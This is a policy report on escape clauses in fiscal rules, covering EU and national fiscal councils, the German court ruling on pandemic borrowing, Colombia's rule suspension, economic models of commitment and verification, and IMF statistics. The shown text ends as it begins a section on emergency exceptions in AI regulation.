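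The Board compared councils' verdicts on one national rule per country with the Commission's later calculations of whether budgets had met the numerical limits. The comparison covers 21 countries in the years before the pandemic. In twelve of them, the two sources found compliance equally often. Eight councils found it more often than the Commission's figures did, and only Ireland's found it less often. Some of the gaps are very wide:

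| Country | Years in which the budget met the numerical limit | Years in which the council found compliance |
|---|---|---|
| France | 14% | 86% |
| Italy | 0% | 80% |
| Portugal | 17% | 83% |
| Slovakia | 17% | 50% |
| Ireland | 100% | 86% |

The figures do not prove that the councils were too lenient, because the Commission's calculations use revised estimates of the business cycle, while the councils had only the estimates available at the time. National law may also permit deviations that a numerical check does not account for. But the gap tends to be largest in countries with very high debt, where a firm verdict matters most, and the Board thinks that the councils' deference to the Commission is part of the explanation.

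Councils also differ in how well they could challenge a government's claim of an emergency. More than half rely on fairly simple methods, such as describing budget risks or comparing the government's forecast with others. Only about a fifth, including the Spanish, Irish and Italian councils, produce their own budget forecasts. A council without its own forecast can still spot an implausible claim, but in a fast-moving crisis it may have little evidence to dispute the finance ministry's figures.

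### A court that annulled €60 billion of borrowing

Courts can have powers that fiscal councils lack. Germany's constitution limits the federal government's structural borrowing to 0.35% of GDP, a rule known as the debt brake. A majority of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can lift the limit for a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously impairs its finances. They must also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt.

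The Bundestag did this for the pandemic and authorised €240 billion of borrowing for 2021, but €60 billion of that was not needed that year. The new government transferred the unused borrowing authority to a climate fund for use in later years. It argued that public investment in climate protection would help the economy recover from the pandemic. The Bundestag approved the transfer in January 2022 as an amendment to the 2021 budget, after the budget year had ended.

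Members of the conservative opposition challenged the law, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void. The judges accepted that the pandemic had been an emergency, but held that emergency borrowing must also be connected to the emergency and that parliament had not adequately explained how the climate fund met this condition. Parliament has some latitude in choosing its response, but it must justify the connection more carefully as more time passes after the original shock.

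The court also ruled that if parliament declares an emergency for one year, it cannot save the borrowing authority for later years, when there may be no emergency. It ruled too that parliament could not amend the 2021 budget after the year was over. The judges enforced limits on both the duration and the purpose of the borrowing without having to decide how bad the economy had to be.

Fiscal councils worried about this kind of spending, but a council could only have published its disagreement. The German court could strike down the law, and when it did, the government lost €60 billion of planned funding and had to revise its budgets. Judicial review also has drawbacks. The ruling came almost two years after the vote, when other plans already depended on the money, and the court could act only because enough members of parliament had brought a case.

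The court had made it harder to use an old emergency for new purposes, but the government's response showed that parliament could still declare another one. The judgment cast doubt on other borrowing that the government had stored up in the same way, including money for the energy crisis. In December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for that year, which provided a new legal basis for borrowing that had already taken place.

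### A council that opposed the activation

Colombia's fiscal council, the Autonomous Committee of the Fiscal Rule, opposed the suspension of the country's fiscal rule from the start. The rule limits the budget deficit according to the level of public debt. A committee of senior economic officials, chaired by the finance minister, may suspend it after an extraordinary event or when macroeconomic stability is at risk. The officials must first obtain the fiscal council's opinion but do not have to follow it.

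In June 2025 the government decided to suspend the rule for three years, citing weak tax revenue and spending commitments that it could not quickly reduce. The council gave an unfavourable opinion. It found that these problems did not meet the conditions for using the clause, because they came from a persistent imbalance between revenue and spending rather than an extraordinary shock. The government went ahead anyway and forecast a deficit of 7.1% of GDP for that year.

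An abrupt return to the limit might have damaged the economy, and openly suspending the rule may have been better than breaking it. The government could use these points to argue for correcting the deficit gradually, but so could any government that has overspent. If the need for large cuts is enough to establish an emergency, a government can qualify for the escape clause by letting its deficit grow.

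The council's opposition did not stop the suspension, but it showed parliament, voters and lenders that the official adviser rejected the government's grounds. The credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P downgraded Colombia later that month. Both were already concerned about the deficit and the debt, so nobody can say how much the council's opinion or the suspension contributed.

Hardly anyone disputed the emergency in 2020, so the European councils' agreement that it existed is little evidence of whether they would resist a government with a weak case. The Colombian council did resist, but its opinion was only advisory. This single case cannot show how often such warnings deter governments from trying to suspend their fiscal rules, because a government that drops the idea after a private conversation with its council leaves no decision to examine.

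## What economic theory says about escape clauses and independent verification

Colombia's government and its fiscal council disagreed about whether weak tax revenue counted as an emergency. Economists use a simple model of such disputes in which a government knows its spending needs better than anyone else but wants to spend more than it should. If nobody can check its claims, the best rule is often a cap with no exceptions. An escape clause can improve on the cap if somebody can check the claims at a reasonable cost and the result determines what the government may do.

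### A government that knows more and wants more

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) begins with a person saving for the future. She expects to be tempted to spend too much, so she would like to limit her later spending in advance. But she may also have a genuine need for the money later, and only she will be able to judge how great that need is. The stricter the limit, the less she can spend to meet it. Economists call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility.

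The same reasoning applies to budget rules. Citizens value public spending, but the government in office values it even more, perhaps because its successors will have to repay the debt. Without this bias, the public could let governments decide how much to spend. The law could instead set the right level of spending for each shock if outsiders could observe and prove how bad it was, but they cannot see what governments see. Even with better information, no constitution could list the right policy for every possible event, as Halac and Yared note in an earlier article on fiscal rules.

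As an invented example, suppose the right deficit in a given year is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 8% of GDP, depending on the shock. Only the government knows the right figure, and it always wants a deficit 2 points higher. The loss to the public is the square of the gap between the actual deficit and the right one, so a gap of 2 points means a loss of 4 and a gap of 4 points means a loss of 16. A government with full discretion overshoots by 2 points every year, so the average loss is 4.

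### Why a cap can be the best rule when nobody can check

If the rule-maker cannot verify the shock, it gains nothing by asking the government how severe the shock is, because the government will give whatever answer permits the spending it wants. The rule-maker can only decide which deficits to allow and let the government choose among them.

Some requests are plainly excessive. In the example, a government that needs a deficit of 7% wants 9%, but no shock ever justifies more than 8%. A cap at 8% therefore does no harm. The rule-maker can then ask whether a lower cap would be better still. A small change in the cap affects only the governments that the cap actually constrains, so the rule-maker should compare the cap with what those governments need on average:

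- A cap of 8% constrains governments that need between 6% and 8%. They need 7% on average, so the cap is too high.
- A cap of 7% constrains those that need between 5% and 8%. They need 6.5% on average, so it is still too high.
- A cap of 6% constrains those that need between 4% and 8%. They need exactly 6% on average, so there is no reason to lower it further.

So the best cap is 6%. Governments that need a deficit of less than 4% still run the deficit they want, which is 2 points more than they need. The rest all run a deficit of 6%, which is too much for some and too little for others. The average loss falls from 4 to about 2.67.

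Amador and colleagues prove that treating all the most severe cases alike is a general feature of the best rule in their model. This is uncomfortable for anyone designing an emergency provision, because the governments with the greatest needs get no flexibility. They get none because their requests look the same as exaggerated ones.

The rule-maker might also forbid some deficits below the cap. If it banned deficits between 3% and 4%, governments that wanted 3.3% would have to settle for 3%, which is an improvement, but those that wanted 3.7% would go up to 4%. When all shocks are equally likely, the harm from the second group outweighs the gain from the first. A plain cap is therefore best unless shocks become rarer very quickly as they get more severe. The weaker the government's bias, the more likely it is that a plain cap is best.

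Real emergencies may not satisfy the condition. Suppose there are only two kinds of year, ordinary ones in which the right deficit is 2% and disasters in which it is 10%, and the government always wants 2 points more than the right deficit. If the rule allows only 2% or 10%, the government will choose 2% in an ordinary year, because that is closer than 10% to the 4% it wants. In a disaster it will choose 10%. Both choices are right, and nobody has to verify which kind of year it is. This works only because the two cases are so far apart. When shocks come in every size, as recessions do, some governments will need a deficit of 5% or 6%, which the rule forbids.

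A rule could also attach a penalty to high spending that benefits nobody, which economists call money burning. *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the 2006 results by showing that such waste can be part of the best rule, even for the most severe shocks. An earlier version, *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2012), traced the difference to cases in which the best plan leaves nothing to spend in one of the periods. Government budgets rarely come near that extreme, so the argument for a cap still holds, but whether a cap is optimal depends on more than the distribution of shocks.

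### Adding a check and an escape clause

The case for a plain cap changes if somebody can find out how bad the shock really is. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add a check that reveals the truth but costs something, such as an auditor's time or a delay. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, had set out the model in a working paper with full proofs. They call their main solution a "threshold with an escape clause". It works as follows:

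1. The government may choose any deficit up to a cap without giving reasons.
2. If it wants more, it can ask for a check.
3. If the check shows that its need is above a second, higher threshold, it may run the deficit that is right for its situation, but not the larger one it would prefer.
4. If its need turns out to be below that threshold, it gains nothing from having asked.

Some governments need a larger deficit than the cap allows, but not one large enough to reach the second threshold. They must stay within the cap, because the benefit of letting them run a larger deficit would be less than the cost of checking whether they need it.

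The clause gives governments with severe needs the right deficit and allows a stricter cap for everyone else. The cap can be stricter because it no longer has to leave room for disasters, and a government with a modest need cannot pass itself off as one with a severe need. Halac and Yared find that these benefits make the clause the best possible rule when checks are cheap enough. Checking every government is never best, however, because no check is needed before allowing a government the lowest deficit that any shock would justify.

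Trade agreements use the same design. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how members of the World Trade Organization may set any tariff below an agreed maximum but must verify their circumstances to go above it. A higher maximum means fewer checks but leaves governments freer to harm their trading partners.

### Comparing a cap, discretion and a checked escape

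In the same invented economy, the rule-maker now lowers the cap to 4% and allows an escape for governments that need more than 6%. Each check costs 1, as much as a one-point error in the deficit.

A quarter of the time, the government needs a deficit of less than 2% and runs the one it wants, which is 2 points larger than it needs, for a loss of 4. Half the time, it needs between 2% and 6% and runs a deficit of 4%, for an average loss of about 1.33. In the remaining quarter, it asks for a check and receives exactly what it needs, so the only loss is the cost of the check. The average loss across all cases is about 1.92.

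| Rule | Average loss (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Full discretion | 4.00 |
| Cap of 4%, no escape | 4.00 |
| Cap of 6%, no escape (the best plain cap) | 2.67 |
| Cap of 4%, with a checked escape for needs above 6% | 1.92 |

A 4% cap with no escape is as bad as having no rule, because it does so much harm in severe years. Adding a checked escape to the cap produces the best of the four rules. But if the check were a formality that every government passed, all governments would ask for the escape. They would then have full discretion again, and the public would also bear the cost of the checks.

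The escape clause's advantage also depends on how much each check adds to the loss. If a check adds 4, the clause does only as well as the best plain cap, and above 4 it does worse. If a check adds 1, the rule-maker could do better by using checks far more often. The best rule of this form would set a cap of 1% and check any need above 2%, which would lower the average loss to about 0.83. But the government would then use the clause in three years out of four, too often for an emergency provision. In the model, the clause is used rarely only if severe shocks are rare or each check adds a lot to the loss.

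### When checks are expensive

Halac and Yared construct cases in which, when checking has an intermediate cost, the best rule is to check only middling requests and let the largest through unchecked. The logic resembles that of the two-deficit rule. A government with a small need does not want an enormous deficit, so it is unlikely to ask for one. But it might pretend to have a middling need, so checking middling requests is useful. Leaving the largest requests unchecked saves money.

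Such a rule requires the rule-maker to do things that it will later regret. Governments with moderate needs could avoid the check by claiming a disaster, so the rule has to make the check attractive by allowing them a larger deficit than they need. After confirming that a government needs a 5% deficit, the rule-maker may have to allow 6%. It also has to penalise a government that asks for a check when its need is too small, even though by then both sides would prefer to agree on the right deficit.

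If the rule-maker cannot keep such promises, the odd rule fails. Halac and Yared find that the ordinary escape clause is then the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile at all. After a check, it gives a qualifying government the deficit that is right for it, so the rule-maker has no reason to go back on its word.

This result holds only when the failure of commitment is mild, meaning that the rule-maker still reliably carries out every check a government requests and enforces the limits it finally sets. If it lets a government exceed the cap after a failed check, or without any check, the clause no longer separates severe needs from modest ones.

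In practice, a rule-maker that always grants the right deficit after a check will also attract applications from governments that need only slightly more than the cap allows. In the example, a government that needs 5% would apply to escape a cap of 4%, since it has nothing to lose. Halac and Yared suggest that the rule-maker may want to deter such applications by making it burdensome to apply.

Public statistics can reduce the number of checks. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) study a rule-maker that sees an imperfect signal of an applicant's situation. Under their solution, applicants with a favourable enough signal get relief automatically, and any others can appeal, which always leads to a check. The rule-maker does just as well if the signal is public. The EU's 1997 deficit rule was a rough version of this design, with a 2% fall in GDP as the signal and a hearing before the Council for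 countries with smaller falls. But ministers judged the country's argument at the hearing, and no independent body checked the facts.

### Making the clause costly to use

A rule can also discourage false claims, even when nobody checks them, if using the escape clause hurts a government politically. The government will then use the clause only when following the rule would be worse, which is more likely after a severe shock.

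In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of monetary policy, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low on average, but the central banker does too little to support the economy in a slump. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the central banker, but incurs a penalty if it does so. In ordinary times, the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal. After an extreme shock, the benefit would be greater, and the central banker, knowing this, gives way and supports the economy. If overriding the central banker carried no penalty, the government would always get its way, and if the penalty were unlimited, policy would be completely rigid. In *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (1995), Eijffinger and Schaling examined the same trade-off for countries exposed to foreign trade.

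Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied a similar idea to trade agreements in 2001. Governments that sign one do not know how hard domestic industries will press them for protection. An escape clause lets them break the agreement temporarily when pressure surges, instead of abandoning it, if they accept a penalty negotiated in advance. If the penalty is too small, governments will use the clause constantly and the agreement will achieve little, but if it is too large, they may leave the agreement altogether. Nobody has to measure the political pressure, which would be nearly impossible.

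In the budget example, a political penalty for escaping the cap separates governments by need. With a cap of 4%, a government that needs 5% wants 7% and is 3 points short. If its losses are squared like the public's, escaping is worth 9 to it. A government that needs 7% wants 9% and is 5 points short, so escaping is worth 25. A penalty of 16 would therefore keep the first government under the cap but not the second. The dividing line is a need of 6%, the same as for the checked escape.

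But a government that escapes this way chooses its own deficit and overshoots by the usual 2 points. The average loss is then 2.67, no better than under the best plain cap, even if the political penalty does the public no harm. If the penalty also falls on the public, for instance through higher interest rates on government debt, the average loss rises to 6.67. The advantage of a check is that it can establish how much the government needs, while a penalty only discourages it from asking. The clause with a penalty does better when extreme shocks are rare but enormous, because a 2-point overshoot then does much less harm than being stuck at the cap.

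The penalty that makes an escape clause credible may also keep governments from accepting the rule at all. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that governments avoid strong commitments largely because of the penalty for breaking them.

The EU's experience suggests that the political penalty for using an escape clause is hard to control. In March 2020 it was close to zero, since the clause covered every country at once and no government stood out by using it. With the national clause for defence, the likely penalty was distrust from lenders, which seems to have deterred some highly indebted countries from using it at first. That may have helped keep debt sustainable, but it did not sort countries by how urgently they needed to spend more on defence. A penalty separates severe cases from modest ones only if it is similar for all governments,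 and lenders charge indebted countries more interest.

### How far to trust a council that is right 90% of the time

In Halac and Yared's model, the check always reveals the truth, but real fiscal councils work with provisional data and uncertain forecasts. Halac and Yared expect their results to hold if checks are accurate enough. A very inaccurate check gives the rule-maker almost no information and amounts to money burning, meaning that it can deter applicants only because it is expensive.

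Even a fairly accurate council can be wrong more often than right when it confirms an emergency. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real emergency occurs in 5% of years. The council recognises 90% of real emergencies and rejects 90% of false claims. The government claims an emergency every year. Over 1,000 years, the results would be:

| | Council confirms | Council rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
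| Real emergency | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No emergency | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The council confirms 140 emergencies, but only 45 of them (32%) are real. False claims are so much more common than real emergencies that a 10% error rate produces more mistaken confirmations than correct ones. The council's rejections are far more reliable, with 855 out of 860 (more than 99%) correct. For 90% of its confirmations to be right, it would have to accept no more than about one in 190 false claims.

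The result depends heavily on how often the government makes false claims. If it claims an emergency in every year that has one but in only a tenth of the other years, the council confirms 45 real emergencies and between 9 and 10 false ones. About 83% of its confirmations are then right, even though the council is no better at judging claims than before. Its confirmations are thus more reliable when something else, such as a political penalty, discourages frivolous claims, so the two approaches work better together than either does alone.

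A second opinion also helps if it is independent. If another council with the same accuracy reviews every confirmation and makes unrelated mistakes, about 81% of the claimed emergencies that both confirm are real. But requiring both to confirm means missing nearly one real emergency in five. If both councils rely on the same Commission forecast, they will often make the same mistake, and the second confirmation will add little. This is a reason to fund councils that produce their own forecasts.

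Even if the council's confirmation means only a 32% chance of a real emergency, the rule-maker should still relax the rule if wrongly refusing relief does more than about twice as much harm as wrongly granting it. In a collapse like that of 2020, wrongly refusing relief could do many times more harm than wrongly granting it. The argument is weaker for the later years of a suspension, when the economy has recovered and extra borrowing may add to inflation.

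The 5% figure applies to a year about which nobody knows anything in advance. But in March 2020, an emergency was almost certain before any council gave its opinion. A council's opinion adds the most information when the case could go either way. If the chance that an emergency is continuing is 50%, a council that is right 90% of the time raises that chance to 90% by confirming the emergency, or lowers it to 10% by rejecting it. Councils should therefore be more useful for decisions about extensions than for the first activation, at least if they judge recoveries as well as they judge collapses.

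### Where the EU differs from the models

In Halac and Yared's model, the result of the check determines how much the government may spend. EU law has no binding verifier, since the Fiscal Board and the national councils only advise. The model also separates the rule-maker from the governments it restrains, whereas the EU finance ministers who vote on the clause belong to those governments. A minister who refuses another country's request may need that country's support later, and when all countries want relief, nobody on the Council has an interest in a strict check. The Commission can partly compensate by declining to propose activation, as it did in March 2026.

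The shock is also much harder to define in practice than in the models, where it is a single number that a check can reveal. In 2022 the Commission and the Fiscal Board both expected growth but disagreed about whether to extend the clause. No audit could have settled the disagreement, because the law did not specify what to measure. Defence fits the models even less well, since how much a government needs to spend depends partly on its own strategy.

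Governments did not clearly know more than the Commission in March 2020, either, since everyone was guessing about the pandemic. The assumption that governments hold private information is more realistic for budget details, such as whether a wage subsidy is still needed or a "temporary" programme will really end. A verifier might therefore do more good by examining what governments spend on than by ruling on the state of the economy. The German constitutional court did something similar when it asked whether the climate fund had anything to do with the pandemic.

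The models also depend on the spending cap being enforced after an escape is refused. Halac and Yared show that a false claim is penalized enough if the government ends up with the spending it would have had without asking. But this requires the cap to hold, and the EU's reluctance to open excessive deficit procedures makes that doubtful. A government that can exceed the cap with little risk loses little when the Council refuses an escape, so it has less reason to submit to a check.

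Finally, Halac and Yared's model of checking covers a single decision, so it is no guide to when a suspension should end. Their earlier article on fiscal rules includes shocks that persist from one year to the next, but no checks. Persistence makes an extension harder to judge than a first activation. A government coming out of a bad year may know more than outsiders about how long its difficulties will last, and it has the same reason as before to exaggerate them.

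## What the statistics show about suspended rules and fiscal councils

The models in the previous section work only if governments keep to their caps when they get no escape. But before 2020, many governments exceeded their limits even though hardly any escape clauses were in force. About 50 countries suspended their rules during the pandemic, and a larger share of countries exceeded their deficit limits in 2024 than in the decade before. Countries with stronger fiscal councils tend to have smaller budget surprises, but the difference is modest and the councils may not be the cause.

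### How many countries suspended their rules

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) maintains a database of budget rules, which now covers 123 economies. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, use it to count the countries with an escape clause in force each year:

| | 2010–19 (yearly average) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
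| Countries with an active escape clause | 1.6 | 52 | 48 | 38 | 36 | 10 |

The few earlier cases include the Bahamas, which activated its clause after a hurricane in 2019, and Iceland, which did so after an airline went bankrupt. Iceland later extended its suspension through 2025 because of the pandemic.

The table counts countries, not separate decisions. The total fell by 26 in 2024, just after the general escape clause had lapsed for the EU's 27 members, so most of that fall probably resulted from a single EU decision. The table therefore contains fewer independent cases of how governments behave under an escape clause than its totals suggest.

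The count also depends on what qualifies as using a clause. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Davoodi, Elger and colleagues, 2022), an earlier IMF paper with the same main title, found that over 30 countries had invoked a clause. It separately counted governments that suspended their rules without a clause and the nearly 20 that changed the limits.

Some governments had escape clauses that did not fit the pandemic. Poland's clause covered wars and natural disasters but not epidemics. The government suspended its spending rule and added epidemics to the clause. It also introduced a numerical trigger, which is met when forecast growth is 2 percentage points below the average of the previous six years. Peru considered its clause too restrictive for the pandemic and suspended its rules instead.

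According to The Business Post's *Pandemic tests resilience and credibility of fiscal rules* (2022), nearly 40% of economies with fiscal rules activated escape clauses in the pandemic, compared with 5% in the global financial crisis. Many rules had no escape clause in 2008, so the comparison may overstate how much more willing governments became to set rules aside. Davoodi and colleagues report that nearly 30% of countries with national rules changed or suspended them between 2008 and 2010. By 2020, many more governments had a legal way to suspend their rules and didn't have to improvise.

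### End dates and ways back

Escape clauses often specify when a government can invoke them, but many set no limit on how long the suspension can last. *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports that suspensions often lasted three to four years, even after the shock had subsided. Among clauses with a time limit, the average limit is 1.7 years, according to Alonso and colleagues. The EU's suspension of three years and nine months was therefore fairly typical of the pandemic but more than twice the average written limit.

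In 2024, about 40% of countries with fiscal rules had a correction mechanism to guide their return to the rules, up from 4% in 2000. The share was about 30% among emerging economies and 10% among low-income ones.

The existing mechanisms vary widely. Davoodi and colleagues report that Switzerland records extraordinary deficits in a separate account, which the government must balance with surpluses over six years. Georgia and Panama require a return to the limits within a few years but do not necessarily make the government compensate for the extra borrowing. Germany requires repayment "within a reasonable time frame", which is open to interpretation.

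A written plan for returning to a fiscal rule does not guarantee that a government will follow it. Panama still had an active escape clause in 2024. In 2021 Colombia adopted a plan to return gradually to its limits between 2022 and 2025, but it suspended its rule again in June 2025 over its fiscal council's objections.

The most open-ended case is the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a currency. Their heads of state suspended the union's budget rules in April 2020 without setting an end date. A year later they promised to move back towards the deficit limit between 2024 and 2026. The agreement containing the rules has since expired, and Alonso and colleagues report that the members have not formally reinstated it.

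Some evidence suggests that lenders value a specific commitment to correct excess debt. Acalin and colleagues studied six countries, including Poland, Cyprus and Costa Rica, that had adopted rules requiring budget cuts or other measures once debt passes a stated level. They compared each country's borrowing costs with those of a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the change. After a year, the extra interest that lenders charged for risk was more than 25% lower than in the synthetic control, or about 0.75 percentage points on average.

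The effect is large, but the estimate comes from six countries, and a government that adopts such a rule may be making other reforms that reassure lenders. The rules also respond to the level of debt, whereas the EU's general clause needed a plan for what to do after a suspension. The result still suggests that a government can benefit from settling its corrections before it knows which spending it will have to cut.

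### How far countries exceeded their limits

More than 80% of countries with a deficit limit exceeded it in 2020, typically by about 4% of GDP. More than half of those with a debt limit were above it too. Among the advanced economies over their debt limit, the median excess in 2020 and 2021 was 48% of GDP.

Most of these debt breaches began before the pandemic. Davoodi and colleagues found that 44 of the 81 countries they could measure were already above their debt limit or target just before it started. They also found that countries with a good record of keeping their rules could respond more forcefully to large shocks. A big deficit in 2020 could therefore have been made possible by earlier prudence. Denmark and Estonia, for example, could borrow heavily and still stay below their debt limits.

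In 2024, after the emergency, about 40% of advanced economies and 60% of emerging and developing ones still had deficits above their limits, typically by 2 to 2.5% of GDP. Alonso and colleagues cite IMF forecasts that about half of the countries above their limits in 2024 would still exceed them until at least 2027.

They also estimated how quickly such excesses shrink. When a country's deficit is above its limit, on average 58% of any departure from its usual position remains a year later. A country that starts 1.9 points above its usual position would be 1.1 points above it after one year and 0.2 points after four. For debt above the limit the figure is 87%, so about half of a departure remains after five years and a quarter after ten. A country's usual position may itself be above the limit, so a country can return to it and still not comply with the rule.

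### How often governments kept the rules before 2020

Many governments had broken their fiscal rules even before the pandemic. According to Alonso and colleagues, about 20% of advanced economies and 40% of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits in 2009–2019, and about 60% of advanced economies exceeded their debt limits. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025), a summary of their paper, dates the same figures to 2014–2019, so the exact period is uncertain.

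The share of countries above their deficit limits was about 20 percentage points higher in 2024 than in this record, among both advanced and emerging economies. This difference is a better measure of how much conduct worsened than the total number of breaches in 2024, many of which would probably have occurred anyway.

Some highly indebted EU countries had even worse records. Italy had not met the limit in any year of the European Fiscal Board's comparison, so suspending it removed less restraint than it would have if Italy had regularly kept to it.

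Monitoring may reduce a government's excess deficit even when the government still misses its target. A government that always misses its target by 1% of GDP might have missed it by 3% if nobody had been checking. A compliance rate counts both as failures, so the size of the excess is more informative. Alonso and colleagues find that advanced economies with stronger deficit rules tend to exceed them by less. They find no statistically significant relationship among emerging and developing economies.

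Suspended years are also difficult to classify. Legally, a government does not break a rule while an escape clause is in force, so a country that suspends its rule for four years can count as compliant for all four. Alonso and colleagues therefore calculate the compliance rate twice, once treating suspended years as compliant and once comparing the deficit with the limit regardless of any suspension. The second method is more useful for judging whether a suspension did harm. They found that their results for EU countries largely agree with a 2023 database by Martin Larch and colleagues.

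### Emergency and lasting spending in the EU

The euro area's combined deficit was 0.6% of GDP in 2019, and in May 2020 the Commission expected it to reach 8.5% that year. It was still above 4.6% in 2021 and fell to 3.6% in 2022. In June 2026 the Fiscal Board expected a deficit of 3.5% in 2027, almost the same as in 2022. New defence spending accounts for part of the 2027 figure.

By a rough calculation, the 2020 recession accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the 7.9-point rise that the Commission expected in the euro area's deficit, and new measures account for the remaining 3.4 points. The calculation assumes that each point of lost output worsens the budget balance by half a point, and the Commission cut its forecast for EU output in 2020 by about 9 points between February and May of that year. National fiscal councils later put the cost of crisis measures higher, at about 5% of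 GDP.

On either estimate, the recession and the new measures each explain a large part of the increase. Their effects are hard to separate completely because the measures also made the recession milder. A wage subsidy, for example, costs the government money, but it also reduces spending on unemployment benefits and keeps workers paying tax.

Debt ratios rose by more than the deficits alone would imply, because GDP also fell. For a country that began with debt of 80% of GDP, a 6% fall in GDP would account for about 5 points of the average 13-point rise in 2020, and new borrowing would account for the other 8.

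In 2022 the debt ratio fell by around 4 percentage points, the largest decline on record according to the European Fiscal Board. The Board still called the year a missed opportunity, because lasting spending had kept growing even as the figures improved.

A government's deficit can fall while its ordinary budget gets worse. In an invented example, a government collects €460 billion in tax, spends the same amount on ordinary programmes and adds €40 billion of emergency aid, so its deficit is €40 billion. The next year, inflation raises its revenue by 10%, to €506 billion. The government halves the emergency aid but increases ordinary spending by 11%, to about €511 billion. Its deficit falls to about €25 billion, but its ordinary budget, which was balanced a year earlier, is now about €5 billion short.

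Something similar seems to have happened in the EU. The drop in crisis measures between 2021 and the 2022 budgets should have cut deficits by about 3 percentage points of GDP, even before any extra revenue from inflation, but the EU's combined deficit fell by only a little over 1 point. The European Fiscal Board attributes much of the difference to growth in underlying spending and to energy aid, most of which was not targeted at vulnerable households.

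Governments planned some of the extra spending before the war in Ukraine. The Board found that their budgets for 2022 already included faster spending growth than their programmes of spring 2021. Governments prepared those budgets in autumn 2021, when the economy was recovering and the Commission had already said that the clause would stay in force through 2022. This timing fits the view that the suspension made governments less careful, but it does not prove it, because they may have expected the recovery to bring in more tax.

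The figures may even understate lasting expenditure, if other governments labelled permanent programmes as temporary in the way Ireland's fiscal council described.

### Do fiscal councils make a difference?

Davoodi and colleagues report that when the pandemic began, over half of the world's fiscal councils supported activating an escape clause or suspending the rules, and more than a third estimated what the emergency measures would cost. These figures show that councils were active, but they don't measure whether budgets were better as a result.

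Acalin and colleagues tested whether fiscal rules and councils affect budgets, using data from 140 countries from 2000 to 2023. They measured how far each country's primary deficit, which excludes interest payments, differed from the forecast made a year earlier, and checked whether the differences were smaller in countries with stronger rules or councils. Their index scores each council on its tasks, its independence and how well it communicates. A council scores higher, for instance, if the government must use its forecasts or explain why it does not.

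When countries three quarters of the way up the index were compared with those a quarter of the way up, stronger rules and stronger councils were each associated with primary deficits 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP closer to the forecast. Debt was 0.6 to 2 points closer.

In a sample of 64 countries with debt limits, stronger fiscal councils were associated with a smaller excess over the limit, by about 1.5% of the country's average debt. For a country with debt of 80% of GDP, that is 1.2 points of GDP. The average excess was about 25 points, so even if the association is entirely causal, a stronger council would remove only a small part of the excess.

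Acalin and colleagues also use a lenient statistical standard. They call a factor robust if its estimated effect is larger than its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If the factor had no real effect, chance would produce such a result about a third of the time. Most economists require an estimate about twice the standard error, which chance would produce about one time in twenty.

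Acalin and colleagues also cite earlier case studies of Belgium and the United Kingdom, and a 2007 comparison of EU countries by Xavier Debrun and Manmohan Kumar, as evidence that councils contribute to better budgets. But much of this research comes from people involved in the policy they study. IMF staff recommend stronger councils as well as studying them, and Debrun and Roel Beetsma, another economist who studies budget rules and councils, were both members of the Fiscal Board in 2023.

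A council seems most likely to improve forecasts, because it can directly replace or challenge a finance ministry's optimistic ones. Its influence on budget balances is less direct, since parliament still decides how much to spend. None of these estimates measures whether a council makes an unjustified suspension less likely or shorter, the effect that matters most for an escape clause.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

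Countries do not acquire strong councils at random. Voters who dislike debt may elect governments that both borrow less and set up a council with real independence. Acalin and colleagues found a pattern in election manifestos that fits this explanation. Between 1990–2009 and 2010–2022, parties' calls for lower deficits or spending limits became less common in countries without fiscal rules or councils, but declined less, or increased, where rules or councils were strong. Councils may have changed the political debate, but voters' dislike of debt could also have produced both the manifestos and the councils.

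The effect of councils is also hard to separate from that of rules. Alonso and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between the strength of the two, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because Acalin and colleagues tested each index in a separate calculation, some of the benefit they associate with councils may come from the rules those councils monitor.

The effect of the suspension itself is hard to measure, mainly because the general clause covered every EU country at once. An economist would need to compare them with similar countries whose rules stayed in force through the pandemic. Countries outside the EU are a poor comparison because many of them also activated escape clauses, changed their limits or exceeded them without permission.

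Comparing countries that ended their suspensions early with those that waited would not solve the problem either. Governments are more likely to restore their rules once their economies have recovered, so those that did so early would probably have had smaller deficits anyway. The most useful comparison might be between similar countries whose laws set different time limits on suspensions before the pandemic, since those limits could not have been a response to it. But most national suspensions followed the EU clause, so in practice it overrode many of these differences.

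Borrowing costs are also an unreliable guide to the damage, because ECB bond purchases held them down during the pandemic. According to Acalin and colleagues, a long period of low interest rates had reduced the pressure on governments with high deficits even before 2020.

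## Emergency and waiver provisions in existing AI rules

Governments and AI companies have written exceptions into their AI rules. Under the EU's AI Act, an outside authority decides whether an exception applies. In the US government and at Anthropic and OpenAI, the organisation that has to follow the rule decides for itself. These exceptions have few known uses, partly because there are easier ways to avoid a requirement. EU legislators relaxed the rules much more broadly in July 2026, when they postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems by amending the law, without having to find that there was an emergency.

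### Urgent police use of live facial recognition

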